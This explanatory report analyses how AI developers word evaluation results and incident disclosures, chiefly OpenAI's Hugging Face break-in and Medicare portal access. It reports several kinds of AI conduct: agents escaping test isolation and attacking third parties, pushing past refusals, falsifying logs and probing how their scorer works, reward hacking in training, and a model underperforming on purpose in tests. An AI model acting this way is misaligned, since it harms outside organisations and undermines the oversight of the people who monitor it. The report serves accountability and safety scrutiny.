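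The closest recent experiment is a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, though it has little to do with biology. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains AI. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot shows that researchers can measure uplift from 2026 models, but it compares one model with another, so it doesn't estimate uplift over the internet alone.

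### OpenAI's 2024 study and "at most a mild uplift"

The best-known early null result is in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version.

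Participants had up to five hours to write answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. Experts from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students. Completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

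An average can't set the upper limit that "at most" implies. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects, so the true gain could have been well above 0.88 points. It also wrote that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous, so it had no standard for calling the uplift "mild". The wording plays down the result, though OpenAI published the limitations that let a careful reader see this.

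The statistical dispute was about a footnote, which disclosed that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had assessed only that measure and not corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI had compared the groups on several measures, tasks and types of participant. Making many comparisons will probably turn up a "significant" difference by chance, so OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each would need a p-value below 0.5%.

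Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was unnecessary. He said it guards against picking a chance finding out of many results, but this study had one obvious question, which was whether the model makes people more accurate. He added that groups of 25 were too small to show that there was no effect. He also pointed out that in one task, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, OpenAI's level of concern, compared with one of the 25 without it.

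Marcus was right that readers needed the uncorrected result for overall accuracy, and it belonged in the main text. His four-to-one comparison is much weaker evidence. It depends on five people, and if GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group by chance about 17% of the time. Marcus also picked it from five tasks, and a correction guards against that kind of selection.

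Walsh (2024) called the correction the core objection to the study, but the first news reports had already repeated the reassuring phrase. In a passage Marcus quotes, Bloomberg reported that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk of helping people create biological threats. OpenAI had measured the accuracy of written answers, and a slight gain in accuracy is not the same as a slight risk. Semafor was more sceptical and suggested that OpenAI might be playing down concerns because of pressure from US lawmakers.

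The 2024 result is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 is out of date, and since July 2025 OpenAI has, as a precaution, treated its leading models as High capability in biology. Hong and colleagues have also run a newer study that measured eight weeks of laboratory work instead of a few hours of written answers.

### When testers or models fall short

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through good prompts, suitable tools and enough attempts. If testers do this poorly, a null result may reflect their methods rather than the model's limits. In OpenAI's 2024 study, GPT-4 had no browsing or data-analysis tools, and students with the ordinary version spent "a non-trivial amount of time" trying to get around its safeguards. In the 2025 trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped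 a model diagnose it.

One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), explained that such trials measure a model's ability combined with the user's skill at drawing it out. They may therefore underestimate what people will achieve with months of practice or with better tools built around the model.

Real novices also write poor prompts, so a trial that gave every participant an expert coach would overestimate the danger from beginners. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, which suggests that more use alone would not have changed the outcome. But a determined attacker could spend more than eight weeks learning and switch to a better model partway through. The trial is good evidence about ordinary novices using mid-2025 models, but weaker evidence about the most capable people who might misuse a model.

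A model that recognises a test may also underperform on purpose, hiding even an ability that the testers know how to measure. GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on purpose in Apollo Research's tests.

A null result can be much less reassuring if some models hide their ability. Suppose that 60 of the 200 dangerous models in the earlier example recognise the test and do so. The test still catches 95% of the other 140, which is 133, and misses seven, so 67 dangerous models are now among the 867 that pass. The chance that a model which passed is dangerous rises from 1.2% to nearly 8%. Running the same test ten more times would not help, because the same 60 models would pass every time. Testers would need a different kind of evidence, such as a test that the models can't tell from ordinary use.

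### What belongs beside the phrase

A reader can judge a null result only if they know what the researchers looked for, how and for how long they looked, and what they would have missed. OpenAI published enough to answer these questions, as did Hong and colleagues.

| What a reader needs | OpenAI, 2024 | Hong and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What they searched for | Better written answers about creating biological threats | More novices completing laboratory tasks that model making a virus |
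| How | 50 biologists and 50 students, with or without GPT-4 | 153 novices, with or without mid-2025 models |
| For how long | One session of up to five hours | 156 hours over eight weeks |
| What they would have missed | All but very large effects; any help with physical work | A doubling of the odds of success, 64% of the time; any help to experts |

Companies most often leave out the last row, perhaps because it describes the weaknesses of their own search.

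The same questions apply to "no evidence" in an account of an incident, including OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that pays the country's welfare benefits. Suppose a model had access to a company's network for 60 days, but the company kept detailed logs for only the last 30. If a theft was equally likely on any day, even a perfect search of the logs would have only a 50% chance of finding it. "We found no evidence of theft" doesn't disclose the gap in the logs. The network's owner could see how much is still unknown and where to look next if the account instead said, "We searched the last 30 days of logs and found no theft, but we have no records for the 30 days before that."

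## How do developers describe a break-in carried out by their own model?

A developer whose model breaks into another company's systems has to report on an event it may be to blame for. Readers can compare such reports by checking who or what is the subject of the main sentences, what the developer names as the cause, what it counts as part of the break-in, and whether it disclosed the break-in before anyone else discovered it.

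A developer might write, "A misconfigured test resulted in access to a supplier's network," or, "Our model broke into a supplier's network after we left a test connected to the internet." Both sentences could be true of the same event, but someone who read only the first would not learn that a model had broken in or that the developer had misconfigured the test.

### OpenAI's first account

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems and that it suspected an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a long task on its own. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models'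 full ability.

Someone who read only the headline, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", would learn that two companies were cooperating but not that one company's models had attacked the other. The text was much franker. OpenAI called the event "unprecedented", made its models the subject of most of the sentences about the attack, and wrote that they had used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers. It also labelled its findings preliminary.

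OpenAI was more confident about the cause than a preliminary account could justify. It wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. On 29 July, Fortune (2026), drawing on both OpenAI's account and Hugging Face's post-mortem, reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and might not have considered its work cheating. Outside investigators later found that the agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but Fortune's mistake was easy to make because OpenAI had described the models as so focused on the test.

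OpenAI also wrote that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment". By then its incident responders had known for 16 days that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory, the software that supplied the test environment with program packages. The environment may have been designed that way, but the responders' findings contradicted the description.

A sentence about detection was misleading in a different way. Right after describing how a model reached Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Most readers will take this to mean that OpenAI caught the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company's response began on 19 July with an alert about a later intrusion into its own systems. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier.

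While investigating that alert, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two, which suggested that the companies were investigating the same incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail. The July post did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems, so a careful reader could infer that OpenAI had not stopped it.

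The post also gave little idea of how many agents had taken part, referring to "the models" and sometimes "the model". It did not mention that agents had been coordinating through an improvised message board. OpenAI's responders knew about the board, because the day before the post they had disabled 311 repositories used for it. OpenAI first described the board publicly at a security conference on 5 August (Fortune, 2026).

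Officials, meanwhile, wrote as if a single agent had carried out the break-in. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent a multistate letter about what "OpenAI's agent" had done. Six days later, 29 members of Congress led by Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, wrote of an agent that had spent more than four days "loose on the internet". This impression came from Hugging Face as well as OpenAI, since both had spoken of an agent.

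OpenAI added dated updates on 28 and 29 July. It changed its description of the main model from "pre-release" to "an internal-only research prototype", and reported that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. It also stated that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part "in exploiting Hugging Face". OpenAI's August report discloses that on 19 July agents running another internal model regained administrator access to Artifactory. This model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, though its later training was different. The July statement was true, but it covered only the exploitation of Hugging Face, and someone worried about Astra would also have wanted to know about the Artifactory incident.

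### Two reports on the same attack

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The post begins with OpenAI's models getting past their controls and compromising Hugging Face's systems. The July post had a headline about a partnership and opened with Hugging Face's disclosure.

The same day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published an investigation that OpenAI had requested. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so the two accounts are a partial check on each other.

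| | OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI, 26 August | Wijk and colleagues, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Models "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal | Impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents; training had rewarded similar conduct | Agents with impossible tasks wanted to trick the automated scorer |
| Scale | Two models; no count of agents | Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and took four private code repositories | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files; about 700 joined the attack |
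| What staff knew | The security team found the activity "internally"; no mention of earlier alerts | Alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and earlier signs in May | Outside the agreed scope |
| When testing stopped | Not stated | OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July and blocked new ones by 20 July | Outside the agreed scope |
| What OpenAI withheld | Details of flaws still awaiting repair | The name of one affected service, among other things | Most direct quotations of agents' reasoning; details of the main model's training and use |

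The accounts agree on the main events. An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found one another through Artifactory, obtained credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and used them to attack Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Both reports also blame impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. This is strong evidence that agents started looking for ways to cheat when they could not succeed honestly.

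### Where the reports differ

OpenAI's report says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. An agent passed a task by submitting a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into its target. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate any flag without breaking into anything. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. They hoped to learn how to get past this check from other test runs stored on Hugging Face. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

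The model's motive affects how serious the incident looks. A model that steals an answer is cheating on one test. It is more worrying if a model attacks a third party to find out how its own work is checked, because it is then trying to weaken the supervision that developers rely on more generally. The phrase "hyperfocused on finding a solution" describes only the first motive.

The reports also seem to conflict over whether agents managed to falsify records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of their records contained false entries, made by agents that appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases they noticed were small tests of the technique. Both claims could be true if OpenAI was describing different attempts or different logs, but its sentence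 would leave most readers believing the records were intact. According to both reports, the agents were trying to fool automated graders and showed little sign of trying to fool people.

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but its own evidence suggests a less rare cause. In one training exercise, an agent broke into the place where a hidden program was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that probing of forbidden infrastructure increased over one of the training runs behind the main model, and that agents' sharing of unintended data rose sharply. Although the confluence helps explain why the attack happened in July, the training results explain why the model was inclined to behave this way and give more reason to expect other incidents.

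OpenAI deserves credit for publishing those results. The outside investigators could not have supplied them, because the questions they had agreed on with OpenAI did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

### What did OpenAI's staff know?

Only OpenAI has given a detailed account of what its staff knew, because the investigators' terms also excluded the company's response. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. Responders traced a 27 June monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

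A week later the agents' activity knocked Artifactory offline. After discovering on 5 July that agents had administrator-level control, responders shut the system down and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. Hugging Face had cut the agents off by the time OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37 on 19 July, about five and a half hours after that day's alert and 22 days after the alert in June.

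According to OpenAI's report, the board's existence and the significance of the messages were "not apparent to leaders" responsible for incident response in early July. This may be true, but responders had identified the board on 27 June. The report's wording focuses on what the leaders knew, but outsiders also need to know what the company knew and why the information did not reach the leaders.

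Elsewhere OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the same facts with OpenAI as the subject, reporting that it "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Axios' wording is closer to what happened in June, when people saw a signal, investigated it and decided to continue. OpenAI's report discloses that decision, but its introduction gives only the softer summary.

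OpenAI also wrote that the report would concentrate on technical lessons and that the company was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Legislators most wanted to see the material on its response.

### What did OpenAI remove?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The private version quoted agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

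Wijk and colleagues marked important redactions and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This assurance is useful, but they also disclosed its limits. After feedback from OpenAI, they changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone as well as its facts. They also acknowledged that some drafting decisions reflected a concern that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. They stood by their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits.

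Their assurance does not extend to OpenAI's own report. No outsider has publicly given a similar assurance about what that report leaves out.

### How did Congress read the reports?

Casar sent OpenAI 23 questions on 10 August. One was about OpenAI's February note explaining why GPT-5.3-Codex did not need certain internal safeguards, so at least one congressional office was reading system cards in detail. OpenAI replied on 31 August, referring him to its published accounts and the outside investigation.

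Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" two days later. He objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs. He also noted that the investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

The complaint about dates is fair, but the one about access is weaker, because OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and twice invited the investigators back when they reported gaps. The investigators began with access to about 285 agents' records and ended with about 1,300. A more serious limit was the agreed list of seven questions, none of which covered the conduct of OpenAI's staff.

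Casar was also right that the incident was "far larger" than OpenAI's first disclosures had suggested. His claim that OpenAI let evaluations continue after both early alerts is slightly inaccurate, because OpenAI had to interrupt them in July and resumed them two days later.

OpenAI's technical report answers several of Casar's original questions, including when agents reached the internet and Hugging Face, which model did most of the damage, and when OpenAI intervened. According to Casar, the company still had not said how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access, how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, or whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident. He wrote that neither August report included the agents' actual instructions, although both described them.

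On 9 September, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, accused OpenAI of understating the operation's extent. He cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June, and Blumenthal asked why it had not disclosed such incidents. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's disclosure focused too narrowly on the July attack for readers to see how often its agents had behaved this way.

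Officials who distrust a company's account can overstate a danger as well as correct an understatement. Parts of Blumenthal's letter went further than the investigation did. He wrote that agents had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider effort from detection. Wijk and colleagues, in their main findings, describe the sacrifices as experiments in which agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information about the scorer. The investigators found no case in which an agent's stated reason for altering records was to deceive people.

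Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation with a letter dated the same day. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October, and requested internal documents (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). He also wrote that the outside investigators had "limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack and its aftermath" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026), and the investigators describe much the same limits themselves.

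The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that Hawley called the decision to keep testing "reckless". OpenAI's own timeline supports the facts behind the charge, but whether the decision was reckless depends on how much danger the on-call staff recognised. The report does not explain why they thought the run could continue.

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). An agency with that access could check a company's account against the evidence instead of relying on how the company worded it.

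OpenAI responded to both senators with the same statement to the press. A spokesperson called the incident an important moment for AI safety and a warning about more capable AI, and said the company had carried out an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. The statement did not address the redactions or Van Hollen's request.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that Hawley argued for making developers liable for harm their agents cause, and that METR's president, Chris Painter, called for more public information about incidents. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

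At about the same time, California's attorney general issued a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. Unlike a letter from a single member of Congress, a subpoena legally requires an answer. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* adds that Iowa was leading 15 states in a separate request for information, and that the Federal Trade Commission was examining the whole industry.

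### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during "misconfigured" evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations went back to April, and that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. These figures make the disclosure more informative than a general admission of unauthorised access.

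The word "misconfigured" describes a fault in the test. It suggests that someone made a mistake, without identifying who, and it doesn't explain why a model with an unexpected route to the outside world went on to break into something.

A developer can count only what it has found, though "three organisations" also sounds like a final count. In his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Rep. Greg Casar complains that Anthropic had not said how many times its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year. CNA reported that by October both Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating numerous break-ins by their agents.

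Meta attributed its incident to Irregular, its outside testing partner. A contractor may well have made the error that let a model out, but the developer trained the model and arranged the test, so naming the contractor explains only part of what happened. It also raises a question for Irregular's other clients, including OpenAI.

OpenAI had a comparable incident in one of Irregular's tests. Casar's August letter, which cites an OpenAI disclosure, attributes the model's internet access to a misconfiguration and to the model's ability to exploit a security flaw. That explanation covers both the setup and the model, but the word "ability" leaves out that the model did exploit the flaw.

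Google confirmed its incident only after a press report, while Anthropic disclosed its own without being prompted by one. When the press reports an incident first, the company has less control over how the public learns of it, and readers have reason to wonder whether the company would otherwise have said anything.

OpenAI is an intermediate case. It disclosed its role quickly, one day after connecting its models to the attack. But Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and had found the address of an OpenAI system among its evidence, so OpenAI's role might have come out anyway. Prompt disclosure is a good sign of openness about that incident, but a weaker sign of openness about incidents that no victim has noticed.

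### Were the companies playing the incidents down?

The companies can reply that early facts were uncertain. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that changes to an account don't show that public reporting failed, as long as the company dates its corrections and doesn't alter its claims silently. OpenAI dated its updates. Some of its early errors also hurt its interests, since "pre-release" made it sound as though a product close to launch had attacked another company.

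Uncertainty is a good excuse for not giving a count of the agents. Six days of work with a large budget for AI analysis produced only approximate figures, and the investigators had to revise their account as more data arrived. Uncertainty is also a reasonable excuse for misjudging the motive, but it does not justify the phrase "all evidence suggests".

It doesn't excuse the statements about isolation and detection. OpenAI's responders had found the compromise of Artifactory on 5 July and disabled the message board on 20 July. The people who wrote the post may not have known all this, but the company had the evidence and could have written: "We found on 5 July that agents had taken control of part of this test environment. We repaired it and resumed testing two days later, and agents escaped again." That would have revealed nothing useful to an attacker.

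OpenAI acknowledged the severity of the attack from the start, calling it unprecedented, but played down how much warning it had received. The August report largely corrects this, although OpenAI still states in one of the headings that it conducted such tests "in a secure environment".

The companies also reply that misconfiguration was a cause. They are right that the model could not have reached its victim if the test had been properly sealed, but the open connection would also have done no harm if the model had stayed within the limits of its task. A developer that mentions only the misconfiguration implies that better test settings will solve the problem.

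Customers often give agents internet access on purpose, so they need to know how the model behaves when nothing stops it. In its August report, OpenAI wrote that in preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task "can drop over 100x" when it runs with the instructions and software of ChatGPT. This is encouraging, but "can" describes what happened in some tests, and customers who use different instructions or software may not get the same protection.

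## What happened when OpenAI told Australia about a "security vulnerability"?

Hugging Face had already noticed the attack on its systems when OpenAI disclosed its own role in it. But Services Australia, which runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, knew nothing about a break-in when OpenAI emailed it in September 2026. The agency had only that one email to go on, so its wording could have mattered a great deal.

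On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to give a timeline of who knew what, and when.

### From the break-in to the email

In June, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI later said in a statement, much of which IT-Online reproduced, that tasks like this train models to find and interpret published information. The model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

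It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, eastern Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dates the event to 18 June, which may also be right because it was still the 18th in the United States.

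The portal refused some of the model's requests, and the model found a way around the refusals. It ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own while looking for the figure on skin medicines. Australian officials said the portal is separate from the systems that handle individual claims and personal information, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

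OpenAI did not notice the Medicare incident at the time. After the Hugging Face attack, it searched through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. It waited another 29 days before telling Services Australia. OpenAI explained the delay by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

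Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the company notified the government, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article doesn't say whether Altman knew about the incident by then.

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, to a Services Australia address for security tip-offs from the public. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* quotes the opening, which notified the agency of "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". OpenAI recommended that the team responsible investigate the flaw, offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and signed off with "Best".

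The email also said the model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions" sent through the public reporting page, without a private account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or established ongoing access.

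A security specialist would have seen that the flaw was serious, since an outsider who can run instructions on a server can often do much more than read statistics. OpenAI also disclosed that the model had used the flaw. But the email reads like a report from a researcher who found a weakness and stopped there. "Identified" suggests discovery more than use, and a careful tester might leave a small test file as proof. In the passages the press has published, OpenAI doesn't mention that the model had gone beyond what the company had authorised, or that it had been on the server in June.

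### "A potential vulnerability"

The email reached Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday. The cybersecurity team found it 35 and a half hours later, at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, during what the documents call a "daily sweep" of the inbox, and began triage, or sorting by urgency. A daily check should have found the email on Thursday unless that day's check took place before it arrived, so the agency may have overlooked it once.

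After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, staff began "initial validation to confirm that the vulnerability is valid". Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". Work to repair and strengthen the system was already under way, and analysts continued investigating overnight. On Tuesday the team confirmed that the vulnerability existed.

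OpenAI had records of its own model using the flaw, so the agency needed to find out what the model had taken and whether it had reached anything else, as well as whether the flaw was real. Checking that the flaw is real is a sensible first step with a tip from the public, which may be wrong.

The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email and about four days after Services Australia confirmed the flaw. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and the government's AI Safety Institute learned of it the same day.

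Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, during a visit to New York. The tabled messages show government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready, so the government, like the company, was thinking about how the news would come out.

### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI gave three written accounts of the incident in 18 days. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the one OpenAI gave the press after Albanese's announcement. OpenAI published the last as *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

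| | Email to Services Australia, 10 September | Statement to the press, 24 September | Public apology, 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the event | A "security vulnerability" | "Actions we did not intend" | Access in ways the models "were not authorised to" |
| What the model did | Made the server carry out instructions; created and read back a small test file | Tried to look up answers and statistics | Gained non-public access, ran commands and wrote files |
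| What it obtained | Parts of internal program files and settings; a list of files | Information that "included" aggregate statistics and internal file names | Internal files, source code, credentials and aggregate statistics |
| Credentials | No evidence of access | No mention | Retrieved |
| Patient records | No evidence of access | No evidence of access | "Not accessed" in one passage, "no evidence" of access in another |

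The press statement was vaguer than the email. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had told Services Australia that the model had read parts of files and created a file, but it told the press about "internal file names". The sentence is still true because it uses the word "included", but someone who read only the press statement would probably think the model had seen some statistics and a list of names.

The vagueness made it hard for outsiders to judge what had happened. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported the next day that archived copies of the portal's code directed visitors to a part of the service that required no login. On that evidence, the agent might have just followed the site's directions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.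 Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs.

OpenAI's email, which ABC News later obtained, resolves part of this doubt. It confirms that the model needed no password, but making a server carry out instructions goes well beyond opening a page that anyone can access. OpenAI had good reason not to publish the method while the agency was repairing the flaw. It could still have told the press that its model "ran commands", as it did four days later, without helping an attacker.

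The more important change concerns credentials, which are the passwords, keys and similar secrets that let a person or program into a system. On 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, but on 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. There is no explanation for the change in IT-Online's reproduction of the apology or in the reports on it by Anews and TechRadar.

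Both statements could have been honest. OpenAI may have found the credentials after sending the email, and TechRadar reports that the company admitted it should have kept Australian agencies updated as it learned more. Or the difference may have been in what was counted, since a program's settings often contain passwords for other systems, and someone thinking of users' login details might not have included those. The public record doesn't show which happened, and the change alone is not evidence that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone.

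An agency that believes nobody took its credentials has less reason to replace them. "Our review found no evidence" also sounds as if the review was finished. By 28 September, OpenAI was describing its "review to date", which makes clear that the finding may change. Including "to date" in the email would have been just as useful.

The apology is firmer about patient records in one place ("were not accessed") than in another ("no evidence"). The firmer claim has some independent support, because officials said the portal didn't handle individual records.

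### The other government sites

Information Age reported that Albanese also named three other organisations whose websites OpenAI's models might have interacted with: the health and welfare institute that the model had tried first, Victoria's health department, and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Marles told the public that these interactions appeared to be "entirely normal" and had involved only public information.

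OpenAI's apology four days later was less reassuring. At the crime statistics bureau, a model had obtained application settings and operational logs through a public mapping tool. In Victoria, agents had found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve reporting settings and aggregate survey results. OpenAI said it was "unclear" to what extent this information should have been accessible. At the health institute, the agents had tried and failed to bypass access controls, and the material they downloaded appeared to be public.

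"Entirely normal" is a poor description of an attempt to bypass access controls, even a failed one. Marles may have been relying on incomplete information, since OpenAI had mentioned only "activity" on several government sites in its statement to the press. Officials can understate an incident too, especially when they want to reassure the public before they have the details.

After the apology, OpenAI added that a model researching wildfires had used specially written queries to infer non-public details of a New South Wales parks database. By 10 October, OpenAI had notified Australia about a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

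### How ministers read the incident

Albanese said he had told Altman that it "took the company way too long" to report, and that the way OpenAI had notified the government was also unacceptable. Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026) reports his complaint that the company had written to a "public mailbox". He didn't specifically criticize the phrase "security vulnerability".

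Marles called the incident "utterly unacceptable" and "relatively minor". These judgments are compatible because the first is about conduct and the second is about harm. A model that gets past a refusal to reach mundane statistics does little damage, but it may also get past a refusal at a site where the damage would be greater. Albanese later made much the same point when he called the direct implications minor but the issue serious.

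OpenAI's email listed what the model had read and written, which was more useful for judging harm than for judging conduct. To judge the model's conduct, an official would also have needed to know what OpenAI had asked it to do and that it had kept going after the portal refused its requests. Albanese's description, that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", conveyed the second fact.

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, came closer to criticising the report's content. He told ABC that companies should report incidents promptly, completely and to the right place, and that OpenAI's report had not met those requirements. The credentials are the clearest example of what a complete report would have included.

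### What OpenAI told parliament

The government called on Altman to attend a parliamentary inquiry into AI, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. OpenAI instead offered its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who appeared on 6 October and began with an apology.

Kwon's opening statement used a softer phrase than OpenAI's apology of 28 September. The apology said the company's models had accessed the sites in ways they were "not authorised to". Kwon said "not directed to", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Employees do many harmless things that nobody directed them to do, so Kwon's phrase establishes only that OpenAI hadn't asked for the break-in. "Not authorised" at least implies that the models lacked permission, although OpenAI could have meant its own permission and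 not the government's. Kwon's next sentence was "That should not have happened", so few listeners would have been misled.

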